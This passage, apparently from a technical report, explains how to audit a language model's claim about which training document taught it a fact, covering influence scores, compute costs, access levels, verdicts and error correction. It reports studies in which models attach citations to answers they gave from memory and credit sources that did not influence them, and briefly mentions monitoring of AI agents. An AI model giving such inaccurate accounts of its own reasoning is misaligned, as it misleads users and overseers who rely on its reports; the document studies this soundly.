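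The low correlations probably exaggerate the problem for fact tracing. Most of 1,000 random documents are irrelevant to a given query, so a correlation over the whole ranking mostly depends on how methods order irrelevant text. Two methods could rank the irrelevant documents completely differently and still both put the Marrow Bridge article first. But low agreement still means that success with one method is weak evidence that another would give the same result.

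Disagreement between methods also makes abuse possible. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods had given negative results. An auditor could do this to confirm that the model learned the date from the encyclopedia article. Suppose the article had no influence, but each method still has a 10% chance of putting it in the top tenth. With four independent methods, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With twelve, it would be 72%, though methods in the same family are not independent. An honest auditor who tries several methods and keeps the one that seems to work runs the same risk of a false result.

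### Repeating and reporting a score

The best protection is to choose the method before seeing any scores. The method includes the loss, the damping, the size of the compressed gradients, the rule for combining tokens, and the set of documents to rank. The auditor should also write down in advance what result would count as support for the source statement. She should report every method she uses.

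The wording of the question should also be fixed in advance, preferably in several versions. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented biographies written in either legal or Shakespearean English. They asked questions in legal English whose answers appeared only in the Shakespearean texts. TrackStar found a correct source in its top five results for 15% of the questions, while a plain gradient dot product did so for less than 1%. The dot product's top result matched the style of the question 73% of the time. Rewriting the question in a different style could therefore change the encyclopedia article's rank even though what the model learned from it stays the same.

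The auditor also needs a baseline, because a score of 0.10 means little by itself. She can score random documents of about the same length as the article, along with a few distractors, such as pages about other bridges. If many random documents score as high, the article's score is not evidence of influence.

An investigator should measure an influence score more than once. The repeat that takes the least compute keeps the model and changes only the random choices in the method, such as the random numbers used to compress the gradients or the sample used to estimate curvature. The true influence is the same each time, so any variation in the score is error. Using several checkpoints shows whether the score depends on one moment in training, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent. Retraining the model with new seeds captures more of the randomness but takes much more compute.

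Suppose an auditor fine-tunes a model on the 41 sources and 1,000 random documents with three seeds. All three models answer 1931. She uses the same method each time and gets these results, which are invented:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article's score | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.20 to 0.50 |
| Article's rank | 1 | 64 | 23 | | |
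| Page A's score | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| Page A's rank | 2 | 3 | 1 | | |
| Score exceeded by 1% of random documents | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | |

If the auditor had stopped after the first seed, she would have reported the article as the most influential document. With the second seed, the article scores lower than many random documents. Page A never scores as high as the article's best score, but it is near the top every time. Selection partly explains the article's drop. The document that ranks first in a single run often has a score that happened to be too high, so its score tends to fall when someone repeats the test.

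The intervals are wide because there are only three runs. Yu and colleagues also trained three models for each setting in CATT, and their charts show two standard errors on either side of the average, which is a common choice. But with three values, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way if the scores vary roughly normally. With two standard errors, the article's interval would be −0.01 to 0.31, much narrower than three runs can justify.

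The article may have influenced the first model despite these results. To check whether the article's top rank was a measurement error, the auditor can rescore that model using different random numbers. If the article drops, its rank came from the method's randomness. If it stays first, it may have had more influence in that run, perhaps because of when it appeared in training. Either way, she should report that the article ranked 1st, 64th and 23rd, with an average score of 0.15 and an interval from −0.20 to 0.50.

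## What a check costs and what access it needs

An auditor who fine-tunes three models on about a thousand documents can score every document each time. But if the model learned the Marrow Bridge's date in pretraining, the source could be any of hundreds of millions of documents. Someone then has to build an index of the corpus, query it and, if the result needs confirming, retrain a model. The time and compute each step takes depend on the method, and many methods require access that most users don't have.

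### Why nobody computes influence exactly

An influence function needs the inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang put the cost of forming and inverting the Hessian directly at the order of np² + p³ operations, for n documents and p parameters. The Hessian has p² entries and every document contributes to each of them, which accounts for np². Inverting a table of that size takes on the order of p³ operations. For the model with 8 billion parameters that Chang and colleagues trained on 365 million passages, this gives

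np² + p³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸ + 5 × 10²⁹ ≈ 5 × 10²⁹

A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 17 million years.

Koh and Liang therefore used a step-by-step approximation. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to np, the number of training examples times the number of model parameters. However, every new query requires another pass over the corpus.

If random projection compresses each gradient to D numbers, the Hessian step needs only nD² + D³ operations. For TrackStar, which keeps 65,536 numbers per gradient, that is about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which the same machine could finish in under half an hour. Researchers still have to run the model on every passage to get the gradients, but only once, because they can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for every query.

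### Building the index

Chang and colleagues give the size of TrackStar's index of 365 million passages as 87 terabytes. The index stores 65,536 numbers for each passage, or about 2.39 × 10¹³ in total. That works out to 4.0 bytes per number, the size of a single-precision number, if a terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes. The more usual 10¹² bytes would give 3.6 bytes per number, which doesn't match any common format. A corpus 100 times larger would need about 8,700 terabytes.

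An index for text search is far smaller than TrackStar's index, which uses about 600 bytes per token. Infini-gram needs 7 bytes per token, or about 1.1 terabytes for the same 160 billion tokens.

*LoRIF* describes a way to shrink the stored gradients. If a layer's compressed gradient is a grid of 64 × 64 numbers, the method can store one column and one row of 64 numbers each and multiply them to approximate the grid. This takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The approximation loses accuracy, so the method uses part of the saved space for larger grids. Overall, it needed up to 20 times less storage than LoGra for similar or better accuracy. At that rate, the index for the larger corpus would still take about 435 terabytes.

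Computing the gradients also takes a lot of computing time. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how fast their attribution software processes text on four H200 GPUs, high-end versions of the processors that run most language models. The table shows how many 512-token training sequences the software processed per second, by the model's parameter count.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 14 billion | 72 billion | 110 billion |
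|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 613 | 186 | 49.9 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| EK-FAC | 337 | 116 | 38.6 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

On average, the software was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. At the measured speeds, EK-FAC would still take about 109 days, or 10,500 GPU-hours, to process 365 million sequences with the 14-billion-parameter model, and just over two years with the largest model. These are rough estimates, because each measurement covered only 512 sequences and included fixed work that a longer run would spread over more text.

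### Answering a query

Once the index exists, most of the time is spent reading it. In one test in *LoRIF*, LoGra took 211 seconds to score 233,000 examples for 1,000 queries, 96% of it loading stored gradients. The smaller format, with an approximation of the Hessian that takes less computation, cut the total to 7 seconds. Reading TrackStar's whole index at 10 gigabytes per second would take more than two and a half hours, though one read can serve many queries. OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to search a much larger corpus for matching text.

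A more accurate score usually takes longer to compute. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained three models on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training without each of 50 sequences in turn. For GPT-2, the AdamW formula that Deng and colleagues derived had a correlation of 0.845 with the actual effects of removing the sequences. It took 19 minutes for 64 queries, and MAGIC had about the same accuracy and time. Using only a random selection of gradient entries cut the formula's time to 28 seconds and its correlation to 0.762. For OLMo-3-7B, the full version ran out of memory on a 183-gigabyte GPU, while the reduced version reached 0.633 in under three minutes. TrackStar reached 0.374 in about six minutes. Training lasted only 16 steps, so these times are much shorter than they would be for pretraining.

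### Confirming the result by retraining

Retraining can take far more compute than calculating influence scores, even for tiny models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC influence scores to find sentences that help a model learn 15 rules of grammar without being direct examples of them. To check the results, they removed 60,000 such sentences at a time from a corpus of 2.4 million and retrained the model. Accuracy on the rule fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar sentences at random.

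Training the experiment's 275 models, each with 67 million parameters, took about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs. Computing the influence scores took 190 hours on less powerful GPUs. Dai and colleagues write that they could not have done this kind of validation at a larger scale within their budget.

Much of that compute went to testing many rules with several comparison groups. A researcher could test the effect of removing all 41 sources of the Marrow Bridge's date by training only two models, which would take about 41 GPU-hours at this size. By the earlier estimate, detecting the effect of the article alone would take 400 models, or about 8,300 GPU-hours. Chang and colleagues consider such tests intractable for full-scale pretraining because training a large language model even once is expensive.

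If the developer has published checkpoints and the order of the data, researchers can avoid most of the computation by repeating only part of the training, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with OLMo.

### Shortcuts and their errors

Scoring a random sample of the corpus is the simplest way to save compute, but it works poorly for discovering where a model learned something. A sample of 1% of the documents has a 1% chance of including the encyclopedia article and a 34% chance (1 − 0.99⁴¹) of including at least one of the 41 sources.

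Sampling works much better when the model has already named a source, because the auditor can score that article directly and use the sample only for comparison. Scoring the 41 sources and 10,000 random passages with the 14-billion-parameter model would take four to five minutes at the speed in the table. But the comparison is coarse. If none of the 10,000 passages scores higher than the article, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 110,000 of the 365 million passages do.

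Another shortcut is to run a text search first and compute influence scores only for the results. Grosse and colleagues did this for some of their queries with TF-IDF, an older method similar to BM25. *FastIF* (2020) used an embedding search instead. Either way, a document that the search misses never gets an influence score. A search would probably have missed the passage about Gerlaw City, which TrackStar ranked first for the origin of Disneyland's name. Since every document the search returns resembles the claim, the top result is likely to look like a plausible source even if documents that the search missed had more influence.

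Two experiments suggest that this error can be large. Dai and colleagues found that removing the sentences with the highest BM25 scores reduced accuracy less than removing those with the highest influence scores, although they tested grammar rather than facts. In *STRIDE* (2026), TF-IDF scores correlated at only about 0.09 with the results of retraining a 1.38-billion-parameter model.

Researchers can also compute influence scores on a smaller model trained on the same data, known as a proxy. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data generally affected large models and proxies up to 175 times smaller in similar ways, but proxies 370 times smaller tended to predict the large models poorly. The paper tested data attribution itself only on image models, and proxies may work less well for facts, because small models know fewer of them. On a broad set of factual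 prompts, Chang and colleagues' 154-million-parameter model got 16.3% right, compared with 32.4% for their 8-billion-parameter model. If the proxy never learned when the Marrow Bridge opened, its scores are weak evidence about how the larger model learned it.

Some newer systems replace the gradients with a learned approximation. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small network to reproduce the influence rankings of a larger model, and reports that the network processes examples 18 times as fast as the quickest comparable method. The network adds its own errors to those in the rankings it imitates. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that converts a model's internal state into an embedding and retrieves similar training text. Its developers call this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

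### Who can run which test

The developer can run any test that its budget allows, because it has the corpus, the parameters and the order of the data, and can save gradients during training. The AdamW formula also needs the optimizer's state at each step, so for most models only the developer can apply the formula to the original training run.

An auditor with the final parameters and the corpus can search the text, compute TrackStar or EK-FAC scores, and run the tail-patch test. She can't tell how much the article contributed when the model was first trained on it unless the developer also provides earlier checkpoints and the order of the data.

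An outsider with only the model's parameters can download an encyclopedia article and compute its influence score, but a high score doesn't show that the article was in the training data. She could try membership inference, which uses a model's behavior to guess whether it was trained on a document. For example, she could check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the article's exact wording. But the model could have learned that wording from other pages that quote the article.

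A user with only an interface can read the current version of the article, ask the question in several ways, and ask about an invented bridge with a similar name. If the interface provides probabilities, she can compare the probability of 1931 with those of other years. Many interfaces let customers fine-tune a model on their own documents. A customer who has done so can repeat the fine-tuning without one of the documents, which is a retraining test that doesn't require access to the model's parameters. This test is useful only for facts the model didn't know before the fine-tuning.

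#### Using a proxy for a closed model

In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether outsiders could use a proxy when the target model's parameters are secret. They trained proxies on the same data as the target, used them to compute TRAK scores, and compared the predictions with the results of retraining the target on 50 random subsets of the data.

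How closely a proxy's architecture (how its layers are arranged) matched the target's mattered more than the proxy's size. For an image model, a proxy with the same architecture had a linear datamodeling score of 0.32. A related proxy with 1.5% as many parameters scored 0.21, while a larger one with a less similar architecture scored 0.10. For GPT-2, the score fell from 0.17 with an identical architecture to 0.10 with a related model 3% of its size. Training the proxies to imitate the target's outputs made little difference.

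Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution is infeasible if the outsider knows nothing about the architecture. The evidence comes mainly from the image models, since all the text proxies were related to GPT-2, so it is unclear how much a wrong guess about the architecture would matter for a language model.

Influence scores can be informative even when they come from a model that was never trained on the documents. Scores computed on GPT-2 before the researchers fine-tuned it on the documents gave slightly better predictions (0.18) than scores from the fine-tuned model (0.16). Such scores may be useful for choosing training data, but they can't show where a particular model learned a date.

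#### Access to the training data

Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has the complete training data, which is often the hardest thing to get. They note that legal pressure for transparency is growing. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. Two bills in the US Congress, from 2023 and 2024, would have required companies to notify government bodies about their data sources.

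To check the Marrow Bridge claim, a user needs the training text as well as any summary of it. A summary might show that the developer used an encyclopedia, but not whether the developer's copy included the article and gave the year. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models. Many other developers keep their data closed, including some that publish their models' parameters.

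For each level of access, the table lists the strongest practical check of the claim about the encyclopedia article. A small budget here means up to a few dozen GPU-hours, and a large one means thousands.

| Access | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Search the full corpus, then score the article against random passages at several checkpoints | Remove groups of sources and retrain a smaller model, or the model itself if it is small enough |
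| Parameters and corpus | Search the full corpus, then score the article against random passages on the final model | Index a large part of the corpus, and remove groups of sources from a proxy's training data |
| Parameters only | Search public corpora, test for membership, and compare the answer with one about an invented bridge | Train proxies on public text with and without the sources, which helps only if the model's own data were similar |
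| Interface only | Check that the article gives the date, and ask about an invented bridge | Train the same proxies, with the added risk of guessing the architecture wrong |
| Interface with the user's own fine-tuning data | Search those data for the article | Repeat the fine-tuning with and without the article, using several seeds if possible |

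## Judging the model's statement against the evidence

After an auditor has run the checks she has the resources to run, she still has to judge whether the results support the model's statement. "I learned it from the encyclopedia article" is vague enough to fit many results, so besides choosing her method in advance, she has to decide what the statement refers to.

### Getting one statement to test

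The auditor starts by asking the model when the Marrow Bridge opened and where it learned the date. She repeats the questions in, say, 20 separate conversations, varying the wording. She also turns off web search and anything else that gives the model documents to read, because when a model has documents to cite, its citations are poor evidence of where the answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested models on sets of passages in which a value had been replaced everywhere it appeared, so a model that still gave the old value must have answered from memory. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters nevertheless attached a citation to 89% to 100% of such answers, about as often as when they took the answer from a passage. Each percentage is based on only 35 to 70 answers, but none of the cited passages could have supported those answers.

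Suppose the model names the bridge's encyclopedia article in 17 of the 20 conversations and three different pages in the other three. *GhostCite* measures how consistent a model's citations are with the formula

stability = 1 − (number of different titles)/(number of citations)

which gives 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Four documents named five times each would also score 0.80, and even complete agreement would score only 0.95, so the auditor should report the counts as well. In that study, models repeated real papers more consistently than invented ones. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) describes a related test, which asks a model several direct and indirect questions about a reference, such as who wrote it. Models often gave inconsistent lists of authors for references they had invented.

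Consistent answers make it more likely that the article exists, but they aren't evidence that the model learned the date there. A model that names an encyclopedia as its source for every date would also be consistent.

The auditor then writes down the language of the article she will test, which versions count, and whether copies on other websites count too. If she leaves this open until after the search, she can treat any of the 41 documents that looks like an encyclopedia page as a hit. OLMoTrace makes it easier to tell the article from a copy, because Liu and colleagues link most pretraining documents to their original webpages.

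### Five possible verdicts

The tests for presence, support, influence and necessity lead to one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence about the article |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | A search of the complete training data doesn't find the article, or the copy there doesn't give 1931 |
| Unsupported | The auditor can't show that the training data included the article with the date, but can't rule it out either |
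| Supported | The training data include the article, and it gives 1931 |
| Supported and influential | In addition, repeated measurements show that the article raised the probability of 1931 by more than a threshold she chose beforehand |
| Confirmed by removal | In addition, a model retrained without the article no longer gives the date, but still knows facts whose sources remain |

The verdicts describe the evidence for the model's statement, so a true statement can easily get a weak verdict. Forty other pages also give the date, so even if the model did learn it from the article, its statement would probably not get the last verdict. A low influence score also leaves the verdict at "supported", because influence methods miss too many known sources for a low score to count as a contradiction.

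For the Marrow Bridge, the auditor decides to test the English article in any version, excluding copies on other sites. She finds the article in the corpus, and it gives the year as 1931, so the statement is at least supported.

The auditor calls the article influential only if the whole 95% interval for its score lies above 0.08, the score that only 1% of random documents exceed. Suppose the article has the invented scores from the three training runs in the earlier example. Its interval runs from −0.20 to 0.50, so it fails this test. Retraining without the article lowers the probability of 1931 only from 0.90 to 0.89. The verdict is therefore "supported", which means that the model could have learned the date from the article, but the auditor has no good evidence that it did.

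If the model had named page A instead, with its interval of 0.15 to 0.29, the verdict would have been "supported and influential". If it had answered only that it learned the date from pages about the bridge, the verdict would have been "confirmed by removal", because removing all 41 documents lowers the probability to 0.10. The evidence is the same in all three cases, so a model can get a better verdict by naming its source less precisely. Anyone comparing two models' verdicts should check that their statements are about equally specific.

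Without the training data, the verdict would usually be "unsupported", even if the model could quote the article word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers extracted text sequences from a model, removed them from its training data and trained it again. The new model could still complete some of them. Completing a text and having it in the training data largely went together, so a correct quotation is some evidence that the training data contained the article, but not proof.

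### Correcting for an imperfect check

An auditor may also want to know how often a model's source statements are true. She could check many of them and count how many reach at least "supported and influential". But the check is sometimes wrong, so this count can differ a lot from the number of true statements.

Suppose that 80% of a model's statements are true, meaning that the named document did raise the probability of the answer. Suppose also that the check confirms 50% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 statements, the results would be:

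| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| Not confirmed | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The check confirms 42% of the statements, but 80% are true, so it makes the model look about half as reliable as it is. Of the 420 confirmed statements, 400 are true, so a confirmation is good evidence that a statement is true. But 400 of the 580 unconfirmed statements (69%) are also true, so a failure to confirm is only weak evidence that a statement is false.

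If the auditor knows the check's error rates, she can work backward from the 42%. Let t be the share of statements that are true, and c the share that the check confirms. The sensitivity, s, is the share of true statements it confirms, and the specificity, r, is the share of false statements it doesn't confirm. Confirmed statements are either true or false, so

c = st + (1 − r)(1 − t)

Multiplying out gives c = t(s + r − 1) + (1 − r), and therefore

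t = (c + r − 1)/(s + r − 1) = (0.42 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.50 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.80

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%. Researchers also use the correction when one language model grades another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's error rates from answers whose correct grades are known.

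#### Unknown error rates

The correction depends entirely on s and r. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that a single test leaves three unknowns, the true share and the two error rates, with only one observed number to estimate them from. If a check confirms 42% of a model's statements, the true share could be almost anything:

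| True statements confirmed | False statements confirmed | Corrected share of true statements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 80% |
| 70% | 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 107% |

The last row is impossible, so those error rates can't be right for this model. The other four rows are consistent with the data. As a row's two percentages approach each other, the denominator approaches zero, and small errors in either percentage change the result greatly. If they are equal, the formula has no answer and the check is useless.

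Planted facts are the obvious way to measure the error rates. Li and colleagues' fabricated articles would suit this well, because an auditor could test how often a check confirms statements that name the true source and how often it confirms statements that name a look-alike anti-document. But she can't use the published recall of 52.2% in the formula, because recall is not the share of true statements that a check confirms. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which applies the correction to automatic monitoring of AI agents, warns about the same kind of mismatch in its own figures.

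Error rates measured on planted facts also may not apply to facts from pretraining, since Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population it is used on. The auditor can reduce this problem by measuring error rates separately for rare and common facts and correcting each group with its own rates.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers comparing several models can in principle reuse a grader's error rates if they assume that the grader behaves the same way with each model. That assumption is much less plausible for an influence score, because the score comes from the gradients of the model whose statements the auditor is checking.

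Even a careful measurement leaves a wide margin. Suppose the auditor checks 100 statements and measures the error rates on 50 true and 50 false statements of known origin. By the formula that Edwards and colleagues give, the standard error of the corrected share is

√[(0.42 × 0.58/100 + 0.80² × 0.50 × 0.50/50 + 0.20² × 0.90 × 0.10/50)/0.40²] = 0.19

The 95% interval around 80% runs from 43% to above 100%. More than half of the variance comes from not knowing the sensitivity precisely, so checking more of the model's statements would narrow the interval less than checking more planted statements.

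Some designs estimate the error rates without any known sources. Lewis and Torgerson describe one that applies three tests to every subject. The eight possible patterns of results give seven independent counts, which is enough to estimate the true share and each test's two error rates. This works only if the tests make their mistakes independently. Two gradient methods probably would not, and even a text search and an influence score can both favor a long page that keeps repeating the bridge's name.

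### Models trained to cite their training documents

No published study appears to have compared what models not trained to cite sources say about where they learned a claim with the results of training-data attribution. Afendulev and colleagues and *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* test a related ability, whether models can identify sources inside a conversation. The closest experiments on training data first teach a model to cite and then compare its citations with known sources.

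In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to cite the documents it had learned facts from. They wrote 100,000 documents containing facts about made-up people, with each fact in only one document. Each document had an identifier made from the first letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". After training the model on all the documents, they used half of them to fine-tune it to answer questions and cite identifiers, and the other half to test it.

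Placing the identifier once, at the beginning or end of a document, worked poorly. The researchers think the model linked the identifier to the document as a whole and not to the individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, but it lengthened the training text by about 80%. With this repetition, the model's first choice was the correct document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. Placing the identifier once at the end also worked reasonably well if the model first had to recite the rest of the document.

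The researchers also found that copying each fact into several other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations, whereas reordering the sentences within a document improved both. If ordinary training works similarly, forty extra pages about the Marrow Bridge would help a model learn the date but not where the date came from.

Huang and colleagues moved to real documents in 2025 and used the documents' titles as identifiers. They compared two ways of continuing a model's training. Passive indexing adds the title to the end of each piece of text. Active indexing also trains the model on artificial questions and answers that restate the facts in different ways. Some of the questions ask for the content of a named document, and others require citations. The table shows citation precision in percent for Qwen2.5-7B and for GPT-4.1 with three examples in its prompt.

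| Documents | Citation fine-tuning only | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | – |

For Wikipedia and the web pages, precision is the share of citations whose document supports the claim, as judged by an entailment model. For the other two rows, it is the share that match the one document the question was based on. Active indexing helps, but at least two-thirds of the citations were still wrong by these measures, even though the software allowed the Qwen models to cite only titles that existed in the corpus.

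Another test compared a model's ability to name a document's title from its full text with its ability to cite the document for an answer. With many repetitions of passive indexing, the model could name the title for 74.6% of complete invented documents, but for only 6.0% of its own answers to questions. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. Recognizing the encyclopedia article from its text is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell which facts came from it.

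Only the invented documents test where a model learned something. Qwen may have learned a fact about a scientific paper from a news report in its original training data and still get credit for citing the paper. Huang and colleagues did not measure influence, and most of the citations they count as correct fall under "supported" among the five verdicts.

### Memory or a good guess?

GPT-4.1's results suggest that a model can also get a citation right by guessing. Wikipedia articles are usually titled with the name of a person, place or thing, so a model that knows the answer can often guess the title from the question. A model that has never encountered the encyclopedia article on the Marrow Bridge can still guess that one exists and that it gives the opening date. The zeros in the other rows fit this explanation, but they are not a clean test of it because many web pages lacked a usable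 title. The researchers had a language model write titles for those pages, and GPT-4.1 could not have learned them.

Both studies checked for guessing. Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles of the invented documents by their similarity to each question and answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average. A model trained only on these documents had a citation precision of 55.9% when the correct title was among the most similar and 40.0% when it was far down the list. So guessing helped, but it can't account for most of the correct citations.

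Khalifa and colleagues worried that their model might build identifiers from the surname in the question. They compared the ten most likely identifiers for questions about different people with the same surname, and the average overlap was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced the surnames with random eight-digit numbers, which contain no clues, the model's first citation was still correct 39.8% of the time.

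An ordinary model names common titles that could be guessed, so an auditor needs other controls. The simplest is to give the question and answer to a second model whose training data did not include the encyclopedia article, and ask it to name the likely source. If it names the article just as often, the first model's statement is no evidence of memory. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) similarly compares a model trained to explain its own internal processing with a different model trained to explain the same processing. The first model needed less training data, which suggests that it had some information the other lacked, but that information concerned its present workings rather than its training.

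A stronger control changes where the model can learn the date. Researchers could invent 100 bridges and write an encyclopedia article and a newspaper report about each. For 80 bridges, only the encyclopedia article gives the opening date, and for the other 20, only the newspaper does. A model that always names the encyclopedia would be right 80% of the time without remembering its sources. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups (100% and 0%), would be 50%, the same as expected from flipping a coin.

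A better test would be to train a second copy of the model with each bridge's date moved to the other document. If the stated sources change to match, the model has learned something about the source. It may only have learned that the date came with newspaper-like phrasing and inferred the rest, but that information would still come from the document. If the statements stay the same, they are guesses, even when correct. For example, a model that names the encyclopedia article as its source for the Marrow Bridge date even when the date was only in a newspaper deserves no credit for naming the article when it was the source.

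### Training a model on removal tests

A model may also be guessing about its source when that source is in the prompt. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with an answer suggested by the user, and told them to finish by stating what they had relied on. A model could credit the user whenever its answer matched the suggestion, even though it might have given the same answer without it.

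To test whether a suggestion had influenced the model's answer, the researchers removed the suggestion and asked again four times. They counted it as influential if the model had adopted it and gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model hadn't adopted it, or gave that answer at least three times without it. They left out cases where the model had adopted the suggestion and gave that answer twice without it.

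The eleven models had balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that made no difference.

In a method called CREDIT, Zhou and colleagues then took a model's own responses, rewrote only the final statement in each to match the result of the removal test, and fine-tuned the model on them. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. It stayed at 0.50 in a control that shuffled the statements among the examples, so the model had learned more than the format. Accuracy still rose from 0.49 to 0.77 when the researchers counted only answers that agreed with the suggestion, so that agreement could not serve as a clue. They claim only that the model's statements became more accurate, not that it introspects.

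The same design could work for training data if researchers removed documents from the training set instead of from the prompt. Retraining four times for every fact would take far too much compute, but researchers can use one set of models to test many facts. Suppose they have 2,000 documents, each stating a different fact. They fine-tune eight copies of a model, each on a different half of the documents, so that each document is missing from exactly four copies. For every fact, they can then get answers from four copies trained without its document, using eight training runs instead of 8,000.

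Some of the documents should state facts that the model already knew. Otherwise every document would be influential, and the model could score perfectly by always naming one. The researchers would train each copy to name the document if copies trained without that document rarely give the answer, and to say that it already knew the fact if those copies usually give it. They would test the statements on facts left out of this last stage of training, using the date-moving control to catch guesses.

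Such training might not carry over to facts from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on users' suggestions, its balanced accuracy on information from software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53. The extra training also changes the model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards models for mentioning what influenced their decisions, but it measures that influence only once, on the original model. Its researchers acknowledge that the trained model may no longer decide in the same way.

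Facts with many sources would need different labels. If researchers removed only the encyclopedia article, they would train the model to deny having relied on it, even if the model first learned the date there. For the Marrow Bridge, they would have to remove all 41 documents together and train the model to name the group.
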